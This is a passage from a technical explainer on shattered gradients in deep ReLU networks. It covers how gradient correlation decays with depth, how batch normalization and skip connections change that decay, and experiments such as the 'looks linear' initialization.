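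The shortcut can fail, however, if the output is a plain average of the last layer. In Yang's example with squaring units, the assumption predicts a derivative that averages zero, but the true average is 2. The derivation of Theorem 1 is close to this case because it sums the last-layer outputs. Random output weights fix the problem, and ordinary networks start with them anyway. Balduzzi and colleagues say that they chose the sum for convenience, and that the exact quantities depend on it but the broad pattern of decay does not.

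The result for two inputs is less secure than the one for a single input. In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin (2018) used path sums to prove that, for networks of any finite width, the average squared derivative at one input does not depend on depth. He described the calculations for pairs of inputs as "interesting heuristic computations".

Theorem 1 also describes an average over many random networks, not the gradients in any particular one. In a network with a single input, the gradients at two points are two numbers, which may be close by chance. A correlation near zero means they have no tendency to be close across networks. The theorem applies only at initialization, and its authors expected shattering to decrease during training.

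### The same count for neighbouring pixels

In this model, variation across inputs and graininess across pixels are clearly distinct. Graininess concerns differences between the derivatives with respect to different pixels at a fixed input. Paths that start at different pixels have different first weights, so the weights of these paths are uncorrelated. Given random output weights with mean zero, the covariance between two such derivatives is zero at any depth.

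The saliency map of a fully connected network with random weights is thus white noise across pixels, however many layers the network has. With one hidden layer, two similar images can have almost the same gradient, even though both saliency maps look like static. Adding layers makes the maps for different images less alike without making any single map grainier. In a convolutional network, nearby pixels share filter weights, so this calculation does not apply.

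### How shattering differs from vanishing and exploding gradients

Gradients vanish when they become too small to be useful as they pass back through many layers, and explode when they become too large. Shattering is a loss of correlation between gradients at different inputs, and it can happen even when their size is under control. Theorem 1 shows that with He initialization, the variance of the gradients stays at 1 at every depth, while the correlation falls to 1/2ᴸ at depth L. Gradients can also explode without shattering, as in a deep linear network with weights that are too large, where the gradients are identical at every input.

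An average size of 1 does not guarantee that individual gradients are close to 1. Hanin studied how much their sizes fluctuate and found that, in ReLU networks with correctly scaled random weights, this depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths,

β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … ,

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. The average fourth power of the derivatives grows exponentially with β, so when β is large, a few derivatives are huge and most are tiny. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, extended this to many other activation functions. He proved that a simplified form of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs only when the ratio of depth to width is large.

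Width therefore affects only one of the two problems. A network with 24 hidden layers of 200 units has a β of only 0.12, but its gradients at typical inputs have a correlation of less than one in ten million. Widening every layer to 2,000 units would reduce β to 0.012 without changing that correlation. A network with 50 layers of only 10 units has β = 5 and has both problems. Slow training in deep, narrow networks may therefore have causes unrelated to shattering. In experiments on handwritten digits that Hanin cites, β was a good predictor of how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 20% accuracy.

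Balduzzi and his co-authors thought careful initialization and batch normalization had largely solved the problem of gradient size, so they looked for another reason that deep plain networks train poorly. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) disputes this premise and names their paper as one that adopted it. It argues that rescaling weights and adding normalization layers do not in general prevent gradient growth, and that stabilizing a network's activations is not enough to stop its gradients from exploding. If so, gradient size could still cause some of the trouble with deep plain networks. That would weaken the case for shattering as the main cause, but it wouldn't affect the calculation of the correlations.

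### Why shattering might make training harder

Training changes weights rather than inputs, but the chain rule connects input gradients to weight updates. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the derivative with respect to the unit the weight feeds into, multiplied by the input that the weight scales. Since that unit is itself an input to the layers above it, the derivative with respect to it can shatter in the same way as the derivative with respect to a pixel.

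A formula in Yang's paper makes the connection precise. Take the gradients of the output with respect to one layer's weights at two training examples. Up to scaling, their inner product is the product of two terms:

(similarity of the values entering the layer) × (similarity of the derivatives coming back to it).

If the second term is close to zero, the two examples produce unrelated weight updates, even if the images are similar. Since L counts the layers between a unit and the output, this effect should be strongest in the early layers of a deep network and almost absent in the last few.

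Balduzzi and colleagues expected several kinds of harm. Networks usually learn from the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and averaging white noise leaves very little. If m gradients each have variance 1 and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m.

For a batch of 256 examples whose gradients each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 1/2, the averaged gradient has a variance of about 0.50, or a typical size of 0.71. If the correlation is zero, the variance is 1/256 and the typical size is about 0.06. The averaged gradient is then more than ten times smaller, though each individual gradient is as large as before.

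They also expected trouble for momentum methods, which combine the gradients from successive training steps and work best if those gradients point in similar directions. They note that even the choice of step size usually reflects an assumption about how far a gradient remains valid. *Gradient correlation is a key ingredient to accelerate SGD with momentum* (2024) gives some theoretical support to the point about momentum, relating the benefit of momentum to the average correlation between the gradients of different training examples. These gradients are with respect to weights rather than inputs, so the result bears on shattering only through the chain rule.

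There is a good reason to doubt that low correlation is harmful in itself, however. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, consider a simple classifier, logistic regression, whose training examples are all perpendicular to one another. The gradients of different examples then have no correlation at all, just as in a perfectly shattered network. Yet training is fast, because a step that improves the prediction for one example has no effect on the others. Harm comes from negative correlation, where a step that helps one example makes another worse. They call this gradient confusion and measure it by the smallest η for which

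⟨∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ⟩ ≥ −η for every pair of different examples,

where ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the weights. Under certain conditions on the loss, they prove that training with a constant step size quickly approaches the best solution but may stall at a distance that grows in proportion to η.

Sankararaman and colleagues also prove that, with the usual random initialization, their guarantee of low confusion weakens as depth increases and strengthens as width increases. Their experiments on fully connected and convolutional image classifiers agreed with this. They too conclude that depth makes training harder, but confusion is a different quantity from the one in Theorem 1, which does not depend on width. One likely reason for the difference is that confusion depends on the pair of gradients with the most negative inner product. Even if gradients are uncorrelated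 on average, some pairs will have a negative inner product by chance, and these chance values tend to be smaller, relative to the vectors' lengths, when the vectors have more entries.

Shattering could therefore slow training even if zero correlation is harmless, because it removes the positive correlation that would otherwise keep chance disagreements from becoming conflicts. But a calculation at initialization cannot settle whether this is what holds back deep plain networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues called the effect of shattering on training "an important open problem". A companion paper, *Neural Taylor Approximations* (Balduzzi, McWilliams and Butler-Yeoman, 2017), is more definite and names shattered gradients as the main difficulty in training ReLU networks. It investigates whether Adam and RMSProp, two optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, find better solutions because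 they explore more activation patterns during training.

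## What does batch normalization do to gradients?

The prediction that gradient correlation halves with every layer assumes that half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both inputs in a pair. Batch normalization makes this assumption true in an untrained plain network. The correlation still falls with depth without it, but far more slowly. In a network with batch normalization, even very similar inputs end up with unrelated gradients, and the gradients grow exponentially.

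### Which units are on

Balduzzi and colleagues recorded which units were on in 100 untrained fully connected networks with 100 units per layer. On average, a unit was on for half the inputs, with or without batch normalization. But in a plain network without normalization, every unit in layer 50 was either on for all inputs or off for all of them. With normalization, most units were on for about half the inputs.

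Deep layers without normalization behave almost like linear layers, because a unit that is always on is linear and one that is always off contributes nothing.

These figures also determine how many units two inputs share. If a unit is on for a fraction p of all inputs, the probability that it is on for both of two randomly chosen inputs is p². Averaging over the units in a layer gives

co-active share = (average of p)² + variance of p = 1/4 + variance of p.

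The share is a quarter when every unit is on for half the inputs, because the variance is then zero. It rises to a half if half the units are always on and the rest always off, which makes the variance 1/4. Balduzzi and his co-authors found that the share stayed at a quarter with normalization and rose with depth without it. Normalization keeps the share near a quarter because it centres each unit's values on zero, so about half of them are positive unless their distribution is lopsided.

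A quarter is the average over all pairs of inputs, and two similar inputs could share many more units. But in deep plain networks with batch normalization, the on and off states of the units across a series of inputs looked like "static television noise", because the long runs of inputs for which a unit stayed on or off had broken up into short ones.

### From angles to gradient correlation

With random weights and no biases, the number of units that two inputs share depends only on the angle between them. Treat the values that enter a layer as a vector, one for each input, and let θ be the angle between the two vectors. A unit is on for exactly one of the inputs if the plane perpendicular to its weights passes between them, which happens with probability θ/π. Otherwise the unit is equally likely to be on for both or off for both, so

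P(on for both) = ½ (1 − θ/π).

With He initialization, each layer multiplies the gradient correlation by twice this probability, or 1 − θ/π. The factor is 1 for two inputs in the same direction and 1/2 for inputs at right angles, the case Theorem 1 describes.

*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) gives the same expression, 1 − θ/π, as a measure of similarity between inputs in an infinitely wide random layer. Under the gradient rule in *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016), each layer multiplies the covariance of two inputs' gradients by the scaled weight variance and the average product of the activation slopes. ReLU slopes are 0 or 1, so this average is the probability that a unit is on for both inputs.

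Schoenholz and colleagues warn that their framework does not apply to ReLU networks, in which the signal may never settle at a fixed size. He initialization avoids this difficulty, and Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) point out in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that the analysis of correlations still works.

The angle itself changes with depth. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they all point into the same corner of space, which brings different inputs closer together. In a very wide layer, the new angle θ′ satisfies

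cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The table applies the exact angle formula to two inputs that start at right angles. They are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. Hayou and colleagues prove that 1 − cos θ approaches 9π²/(2l²) at layer l. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so θ is about 3π/l. Layer l therefore multiplies the gradient correlation by about 1 − 3/l, and the product of these factors over L layers falls roughly as 1/L³. This last step is calculated from the published formulas and does not come from the papers themselves.

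| Layers | Gradient correlation without normalization | If every layer received inputs at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.0009 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Networks approach the cubic rate slowly as depth increases. Between 10 and 50 layers, the correlation falls by a factor of about 37, whereas an exact 1/L³ law would give 125.

The formula also assumes infinite width. Jakub and Nica (2023) show in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that in networks of finite width the angle eventually shrinks exponentially, because small random fluctuations accumulate from layer to layer. In their simulations of 5,000 networks with 256 units per layer, the angles fell faster than the infinite-width formula predicts. Once the angle is close to zero, further layers multiply the gradient correlation by almost 1. In a network whose depth is comparable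 to its width, the correlation should therefore level off instead of continuing to fall as 1/L³.

Correlated gradients can be a bad sign, because a network that maps all inputs to nearly the same direction can barely distinguish them. Jakub and Nica trained 45 network designs on three image datasets and found that those with smaller predicted angles at the output tended to be less accurate.

### Two nearby inputs

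Batch normalization stops the angles between examples from shrinking. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) studied very wide untrained networks that normalize every layer. Mean-field theory replaces the values entering each layer's units with Gaussian random variables that have the same means and covariances. In a deep ReLU network with a large batch, the cosine between any two examples, measured just before normalization, settles at about 1/π.

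That is exactly the cosine a ReLU layer produces from two inputs at right angles. Subtracting the batch mean removes the part that the examples share, so the examples are at right angles again when they enter the next ReLU layer. This repeats at every layer, so the gradient correlation of typical inputs keeps halving.

The same reasoning shows what happens to inputs that start out close together. Let c be the cosine between two normalized inputs, and let J(c) be the cosine that the ReLU angle formula gives for them. Subtracting the shared part and rescaling gives the cosine after the next normalization,

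c′ = (J(c) − 1/π) / (1 − 1/π).

If c is exactly 1, it stays at 1. If it is slightly less, the gap 1 − c grows by a factor of about π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47 per layer. Small differences therefore grow until the inputs are at right angles. Near that point, the formula predicts that any remaining similarity is multiplied by 0.733 at each layer, which agrees with a theorem of Yang and colleagues.

The next table applies this formula to two inputs that start 0.1 radians (5.7°) apart. Like those in the previous table, its values are calculated for very wide layers, not measured. The calculation also assumes that the normalization statistics come from a large number of typical inputs.

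| Layers | Angle without normalization | Angle with normalization | Gradient correlation without | Gradient correlation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2° | 30° | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 4.7° | 76° | 0.56 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 3.7° | 90° | 0.27 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In an untrained plain network, batch normalization makes even similar inputs typical after enough layers. This helps explain why an image and a slightly noisy copy should have different gradients, which Theorem 1 alone could not explain.

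Experiments support this account. In *Is Batch Norm unique?*, Rao and Sohl-Dickstein (2020) made two similar batches by adding different noise to the same images of digits, then passed them through an untrained 20-layer ReLU network. With batch normalization, the two batches became less correlated with each other in deeper layers, while without any normalization they became highly correlated. They also tested the two parts of the operation separately. Subtracting the batch mean while taking the scale from each example separately had much the same effect as full batch normalization. Dividing by the batch standard deviation without subtracting the batch mean left the correlation intact.

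The correlation between the two batches' gradients also fell fastest in the versions that subtract the batch mean. This fits the one-input experiment by Balduzzi et al., in which the 24-layer network with white-noise gradients used mean-centring.

### Why the gradients explode

Yang and colleagues show that batch normalization also makes gradients grow exponentially with depth when a plain network normalizes every layer. This happens with almost any common activation function, and no choice of weight variance prevents it. In a ReLU network with large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467 per layer on the way back from the output. Over 50 layers, that makes the gradient about 14,000 times longer. The growth is faster in small batches, and their formula gives a factor of about 1.79 for a batch of eight.

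A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the values entering a ReLU layer have mean zero and variance 1. The outputs then have a mean square of 1/2, of which a share of 1/π belongs to their mean. Once normalization has subtracted the mean, the remaining variance is ½(1 − 1/π), or about 0.34, and normalization divides by the square root of this number to bring the variance back to 1. On the way back, the ReLU layer halves the squared gradient because half its units are off, and normalization divides it by 0.34. The net factor is

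½ ÷ ½(1 − 1/π) = π/(π − 1).

He initialization compensates only for the halving. Batch normalization removes what the examples have in common and magnifies their differences, so a small change to one input has a larger effect on the output.

In Theorem 1, therefore, the quarter of units that are co-active is typical of networks with batch normalization, but the constant gradient variance occurs in networks without it. The predicted correlation of 1/2ᴸ still holds with batch normalization, because normalization rescales the variances and covariances of the gradients by the same factor.

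The mean-field calculation relies on the gradient independence assumption, which nobody had proved valid for batch normalization when the paper appeared. But the calculation's predictions closely matched simulations of 200 networks with 1,000 units per layer. The explosion also prevented networks with more than about 50 layers from learning to classify handwritten digits, whatever the batch size.

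### What training changes

Networks with between 10 and 50 layers train even though their gradients explode at initialization. Yang and colleagues trace this to a property of normalization. Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged, since the mean and standard deviation double too, but it halves the gradient with respect to those weights. In the first training step, the early layers receive enormous gradients, which make their weights enormous too. These larger weights shrink the early layers' gradients from the second step onwards, so gradient sizes are fairly even across layers. In very deep networks, the early layers' weights grow so large that their gradients become tiny and they barely learn.

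This concerns the gradients used in training and does not show that the input gradient becomes smaller or steadier. Rescaling the weights of a normalized layer changes neither the network's function nor its input gradient. The first step therefore changes the input gradient only if it changes the relative sizes of the weights.

Correlations also change early in training. Rao and Sohl-Dickstein followed a 26-layer convolutional network without skip connections through its first 2,000 training steps on small colour photographs. With batch normalization, the outputs for two similar batches were almost uncorrelated at first, then became more correlated, and later gradually became less so. The theory of untrained networks is therefore a poor guide to even a briefly trained one. Batch normalization produced the least correlated gradients of the methods they compared. They present this as low gradient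 confusion, but a low correlation does not rule out the negative inner products that define confusion.

### Ways to avoid the explosion

The explosion is weaker when units are closer to linear. Yang and colleagues made ReLU units more linear by adding a positive constant to each normalized value, which keeps most units on. This made much deeper networks trainable. The same change should reduce shattering. If the constant is 2, a unit is on for about 97.7% of inputs, so a layer multiplies the gradient correlation of two typical inputs by 0.977 instead of 0.5. After 50 layers the correlation would still be about 0.3.

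Later work removed the explosion in a special case. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) constructed a network with linear units, a batch size equal to its width, and random weight matrices that only rotate or reflect their inputs. They proved that its gradients stay bounded at any depth if no example in the batch is a linear combination of the others. When a batch contained repeated images, the gradients exploded. The proof uses a simplified batch normalization that does not subtract the mean, but standard batch normalization gave similar results in experiments.

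The bound matters because it does not depend on depth, but it is far too loose to predict the size of the gradients. It limits the average logarithm of the gradient's length to a constant times the fifth power of the width, and for a width of 100 that fifth power is 10 billion.

Linear units are also of little practical use. Meterez and colleagues therefore tried tanh and sine activations, and scaled down their inputs so that the activations became closer to linear with each layer. Gradients stayed under control, and training accuracy on small photographs depended little on depth. But the theory does not cover these activations, and the method relies on functions that are smooth and nearly linear around zero. ReLU has a kink at zero, so shrinking its input does not make it more linear.

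### After training, normalization is part of the weights

After training, each normalized unit has a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, together with a learned scale γ and shift β. If the unit's weighted sum is z = w·x + b, normalization turns it into

γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γw/σ)·x + γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum with weights γw/σ and a new bias. For example, a unit with weights (2, −1), bias 0.5, μ = 1.5, σ = 2, γ = 3 and β = 0.2 gives the same result for every input as a unit without normalization that has weights (3, −1.5) and bias −1.3. In a convolutional layer, all positions share the same stored statistics, so one can rescale each filter in the same way.

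Replacing the weights like this is called folding. The folded network computes the same function as the original, so it has the same input gradient for every image. The normalization step itself therefore cannot be what makes a finished network's saliency map grainy. Any effect must come from the weights, scales and shifts that the network learned while training with batch normalization. Testing this requires comparing networks trained with and without normalization, as some of the saliency map experiments in a later section do. Deleting the normalization layers from a trained network would not test it, because that would change the function.

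### Gradients computed in training mode

Batch normalization can be folded only when it uses stored statistics. In training mode, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, so the score for one image and the gradient of that score depend on the other images in the batch. A saliency map computed in this mode can therefore change when another image in the batch changes.

Yang and colleagues passed two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a batch-normalized network of linear units. The batches became less and less alike with depth. If the network used stored statistics instead of each batch's own, it would be a linear function, with the same gradient at every input.

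Input gradients computed in training mode can be misleading, especially when the batch is very small. In a fully connected network, a batch of one image makes every normalized value zero, because each value equals the batch mean. With two images, every normalized value is +1 or −1, however much the two original values differ. In both cases the input gradient is zero almost everywhere, apart from a small effect of the constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

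Batch normalization in training mode causes a less obvious problem when a program computes saliency maps for many images at once by adding up their scores and differentiating the sum. Each image's gradient then includes its effect on the scores of all the other images as well as its own. With stored statistics, each image's gradient depends only on its own score.

Batch normalization in training mode is especially a problem for SmoothGrad, because its batches are often noisy copies of one image. Normalization would subtract what the copies have in common, which is mostly the image itself, and magnify the noise that differs between them.

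Software usually initializes the stored mean to zero and the stored variance to one, so an untrained network that uses these values behaves almost as if it had no normalization. Studying how batch normalization shatters gradients at initialization therefore requires first estimating the statistics from data, then holding them fixed while computing the gradients.

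## How far do skip connections prevent shattering?

Skip connections let part of the gradient pass back through a layer unchanged, whichever units are on. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that with skip connections alone, the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs to an untrained network still falls exponentially with depth, though more slowly than in a plain network. Adding batch normalization slows the decay further, so that the correlation is about 1/√L after L layers. At 100 layers it is about 0.1, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ in a plain network.

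### Skip connections without normalization

The calculation uses a simplified residual layer,

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + W · relu(xₗ₋₁),

with He initialization. The second term is called the residual branch. A path through the network now has a choice at every layer, since it can take either the skip or the branch. Different paths still have uncorrelated weights, so one can find the covariance by counting co-active paths, as in a plain network.

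The count proceeds one layer at a time. The skip copies the gradient, so it contributes 1 to the variance. The branch also contributes 1, because He initialization preserves the gradient's size. For the covariance, the skip again contributes 1, since it is open for both inputs. The branch contributes only 1/2, because half the units that are on for one typical input are off for the other. Over L layers,

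variance = (1 + 1)ᴸ = 2ᴸ,

covariance = (1 + 1/2)ᴸ = (3/2)ᴸ,

correlation = (3/4)ᴸ.

This is Theorem 2 of the paper. With two layers, for example, there are four routes, which take neither branch, only the first, only the second, or both. Each contributes 1 to the variance, for a total of 4. Their contributions to the covariance are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 9/4, so the correlation is (9/4)/4 = 9/16.

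By this formula, a residual network has to be about 2.4 times as deep as a plain one for its gradients to be equally uncorrelated. That is close to a figure quoted in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020), which says that skip connections alone roughly double the depth at which networks can be trained.

The variance doubles with every layer, which is a separate problem. Dividing each layer's output by √2 keeps the variance at 1 but doesn't change the correlation, because it halves the covariance as well as the variance.

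Theorem 2 also relies on an assumption from batch-normalized networks, that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, even though it applies to a network without batch normalization. Without normalization that share rises with depth, so the correlation should fall more slowly than the theorem predicts. Applying the angle formula for wide ReLU layers to this residual network gives a correlation of about 0.14 after 10 layers, compared with 0.056 from the theorem. The same formula gives 0.034 for a plain network.

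### What batch normalization adds

Batch normalization makes shattering worse in a plain network but reduces it in a residual network, provided that it is applied to the residual branch and not to the skip connection.

Each branch normalizes its input, so its output has a variance of about 1 however large the input was. The skip connections add these outputs together, so the signal entering layer l has a variance of about l. The branch must divide this signal by √l to bring its variance back to 1. The gradient passing back through the branch shrinks by the same factor, so the branch contributes 1/l to the variance instead of 1, and 1/(2l) to the covariance instead of 1/2.

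The variance is now a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2) … (1 + 1/(L − 1)) = 2/1 × 3/2 × … × L/(L − 1) = L.

The covariance is

(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/4) … (1 + 1/(2(L − 1))) ≈ 1.13 √L.

The covariance between gradients at different inputs is the product of the factors 1 + 1/(2l) over the layers. It grows like √L because each factor is close to the square root of 1 + 1/l, and the product of the factors 1 + 1/l, which is the variance, grows like L. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of about 1.13/√L, the simplest form of Theorem 3.

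Some networks also multiply each branch by a constant β, usually between 0.1 and 0.3, to make training more stable. The variance then becomes 1 + β²(L − 1), and the covariance is the product of the factors

1 + ½ β² / (1 + β²(l − 1)), for l from 1 to L − 1.

This product is close to the square root of the variance, so the correlation is close to

1/√(1 + β²(L − 1)).

The table gives the values that follow from the exact products.

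| Layers | Plain | Residual, no normalization | Residual, normalized, β = 1 | Residual, normalized, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Balduzzi and colleagues state the theorem in a shorter form, 1/(β√L), which holds only when β²L is large. With β = 0.1, this form gives 1.41 at 50 layers, which is impossible for a correlation, and 1 at 100 layers. The values they quote for 100 layers, 0.7 and 0.1, agree with the exact products.

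The theorem somewhat overestimates gradient correlations in networks with β = 1. Part of each branch's output is the same for all inputs, and batch normalization subtracts it, leaving a variance smaller than l. De and Smith saw this in a convolutional network, where the variance measured by the normalization layers grew in proportion to depth but was slightly smaller than that of the signal. In very wide layers, the shared part is 1/π of the output's mean square. Allowing for it changes the decay from 1/L^0.5 to about 1/L^0.73, still far slower than exponential, and lowers the correlation at 100 layers from 0.11 to about 0.06. These figures are calculated from the published formulas, not measured.

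Balduzzi and colleagues found that residual networks with batch normalization had the same shares of active and co-active units as normalized plain networks, but their units stayed on or off over longer runs of similar inputs. In networks with five hidden layers of four units each, *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* found more linear regions, and so more jumps in the gradient, with skip connections than without, even before training.

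### Counting the branches on a path

These results have a common explanation in the number of branches that the gradient passes through. Pick a path at random, giving each path a chance proportional to the variance it carries, and let K be the number of branches on it. Each branch halves the covariance, so

correlation = average of (1/2)ᴷ.

In a plain network, every path passes through all L layers, so K is always L. In a residual network without normalization, the skip and the branch carry equal variance, so K is distributed like the number of heads in L fair coin tosses. With normalization, the branch at layer l carries only 1/(l + 1) of the variance. In a 100-layer network, K averages 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. Setting β to 0.1 reduces the average to 0.7.

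The same reasoning applies to atypical inputs. Suppose two inputs share 90% of their active units in every layer, so that each branch multiplies the covariance by 0.9. Over 100 layers, the correlation between their gradients would be 0.00003 in a plain network and about 0.66 in a normalized residual one. Skip connections should therefore make the gradient much steadier between similar images, at least before training. This result describes variation across inputs, not the texture of a single saliency map.

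There is also evidence that short paths carry most of the gradient in trained networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied a network with 54 residual blocks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Most of its 2⁵⁴ paths pass through about half the blocks. To measure how much gradient a path through k blocks carries, they sent the gradient back through the branches of k randomly chosen blocks and the skip connections of the rest. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. From this and the number of paths of each length, they estimated that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

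Veit and colleagues' estimate adds up the sizes of the gradients on individual routes. If those gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the many longer routes matter even less than estimated. The team also trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which kept the routes short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

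### The price of keeping gradients correlated

A residual network can avoid the decay with depth altogether if each layer changes the signal little enough. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a simplified highway network, an architecture that mixes each layer's input and output in adjustable proportions:

xₗ = γ₁xₗ₋₁ + γ₂W · relu(xₗ₋₁), with γ₁² + γ₂² = 1.

The gradient's variance stays at 1, and the correlation is (γ₁² + ½γ₂²)ᴸ. If γ₂² = 1/L, a path passes through one branch on average at any depth, and the correlation becomes (1 − 1/(2L))ᴸ, which approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, as the network deepens.

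The drawback is that each layer is close to the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. At 100 layers, a branch supplies only 1% of the variance of its layer's output. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, describes a trade-off in choosing branch strength. Weak branches preserve the gradient, but the network acts more like a collection of shallow networks than like a deep one whose layers build on each other. Several theories support scaling branches by 1/√L, yet many large language models keep β = 1. Everett suggests that stronger branches may have benefits that this scaling would lose.

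Batch normalization makes the same tradeoff without a chosen β, because the signal on the skip connection grows with depth and makes each later branch relatively weaker. To test whether this weakening explains why deep residual networks are trainable, De and Smith removed normalization and put a single adjustable multiplier at the end of each branch. They trained networks with d residual blocks on CIFAR-10, using various starting values for the multiplier.

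| Network | Accuracy, 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |

Weakening the branches therefore recovers nearly all of the benefit. Normalized networks also failed at large depths when the normalization did not weaken the branches relative to the skip connections, for instance when it was placed on the skip path.

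The row with division by √2 is especially relevant to shattering because the division keeps the signal and the gradient at a constant size, but the correlation still falls as (3/4)ᴸ by Theorem 2. The deepest network in that row did not train. With a multiplier of 1/√d, the path calculation gives a correlation of about 0.61 at any depth, the same limit as for the highway network. The theory correctly predicts which networks can be trained at great depth, but a weaker branch changes many things besides gradient correlation.

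### Gradients of convolutional networks on photographs

The theorems cover fully connected networks in which every pair of inputs is typical. Balduzzi and colleagues tested whether the pattern also holds in convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10 images. They built plain and residual networks of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers, all with batch normalization. The residual networks had one skip connection for every two convolutional layers.

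For each batch they collected the images' input gradients as the columns of a matrix Δ and computed its effective rank,

r(Δ) = tr(ΔᵀΔ) / ‖Δ‖₂².

The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of all the gradients. The denominator is the largest share of that sum along any one direction. For a batch of 256, the effective rank would be 1 if all the gradients were parallel and 256 if they were perpendicular and equally long. Dividing the effective rank by that of a Gaussian noise matrix of the same size measures how closely the gradients resemble white noise.

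This relative effective rank, averaged over 30 batches, rose much faster with depth in the plain networks than in the residual ones. A smaller β slowed the rise further, consistent with Theorem 3. Groups of images still had visibly similar gradients in the 50-layer residual network with β = 0.1, but these groups had disappeared in the plain network of the same depth.

Effective rank is a good measure here because it doesn't change when every gradient is multiplied by the same number, so the exponential growth of gradients in normalized plain networks cannot by itself explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that gradients shatter in convolutional networks and that skip connections reduce this. But it measures gradients, and does not show that their loss of correlation makes deep plain networks hard to train.

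### Networks that start out linear

To test how shattering affects training, Balduzzi and colleagues looked for a way to prevent it without skip connections. The gradients of a linear network cannot shatter, but such a network can only learn linear functions. Their "looks linear" initialization therefore makes a ReLU network linear at the start, and training can then make it nonlinear.

It replaces each ReLU with a pair, relu(x) and relu(−x), and gives the two outputs mirrored weights, W and −W. Then

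W · relu(x) − W · relu(−x) = W · x.

If x = 3, the pair outputs 3 and 0, and the result is 3W. If x = −3, the pair outputs 0 and 3, and the result is −3W. The two sets of weights can change separately during training, and once they stop mirroring each other, the network is no longer linear.

Balduzzi and colleagues trained four kinds of thin convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with depths of up to 198 layers and ten runs for each setting. One was a residual network and the other three were plain networks. Of the plain networks, one used ordinary ReLUs with He initialization, one used paired ReLUs with He initialization, and one used paired ReLUs with the "looks linear" initialization. The two with He initialization steadily lost accuracy as depth increased. At 198 layers, the one with ordinary ReLUs did worse than a linear classifier, which reaches 40% accuracy. The "looks linear" network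 performed about as well as the residual network, which the researchers took as a sign that shattering accounts for much of the difficulty of training very deep networks.

The comparison with the other paired-ReLU network rules out the change of activation function as the cause. But the "looks linear" network also had orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, while the others had independent Gaussian weights. Starting out linear and having orthogonal weights each affect training, and the experiment changes both at once.

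Orthogonal weights can give a network dynamical isometry, which means that small changes to the input, in any direction, produce output changes of about the same length. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, found that ordinary ReLU networks cannot have this property, while deep linear networks can if their weights are orthogonal. In their experiments, nonlinear networks with dynamical isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than networks without it. The "looks linear" network begins as a deep linear network with orthogonal weights, so its success could come from dynamical isometry rather than unshattered gradients.

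In *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018) trained fully connected networks with up to ten hidden layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using either mirrored Gaussian or mirrored orthogonal weights. Both consistently beat He initialization, and the orthogonal version was more reliable. Mirroring therefore helps even without dynamical isometry. However, ten layers is a modest depth, and mirroring also removes another fault of unnormalized ReLU networks, in which different inputs become almost indistinguishable in the deeper layers. Burkholz and Dubatovka attribute the difficulty of training to this growing similarity of inputs.

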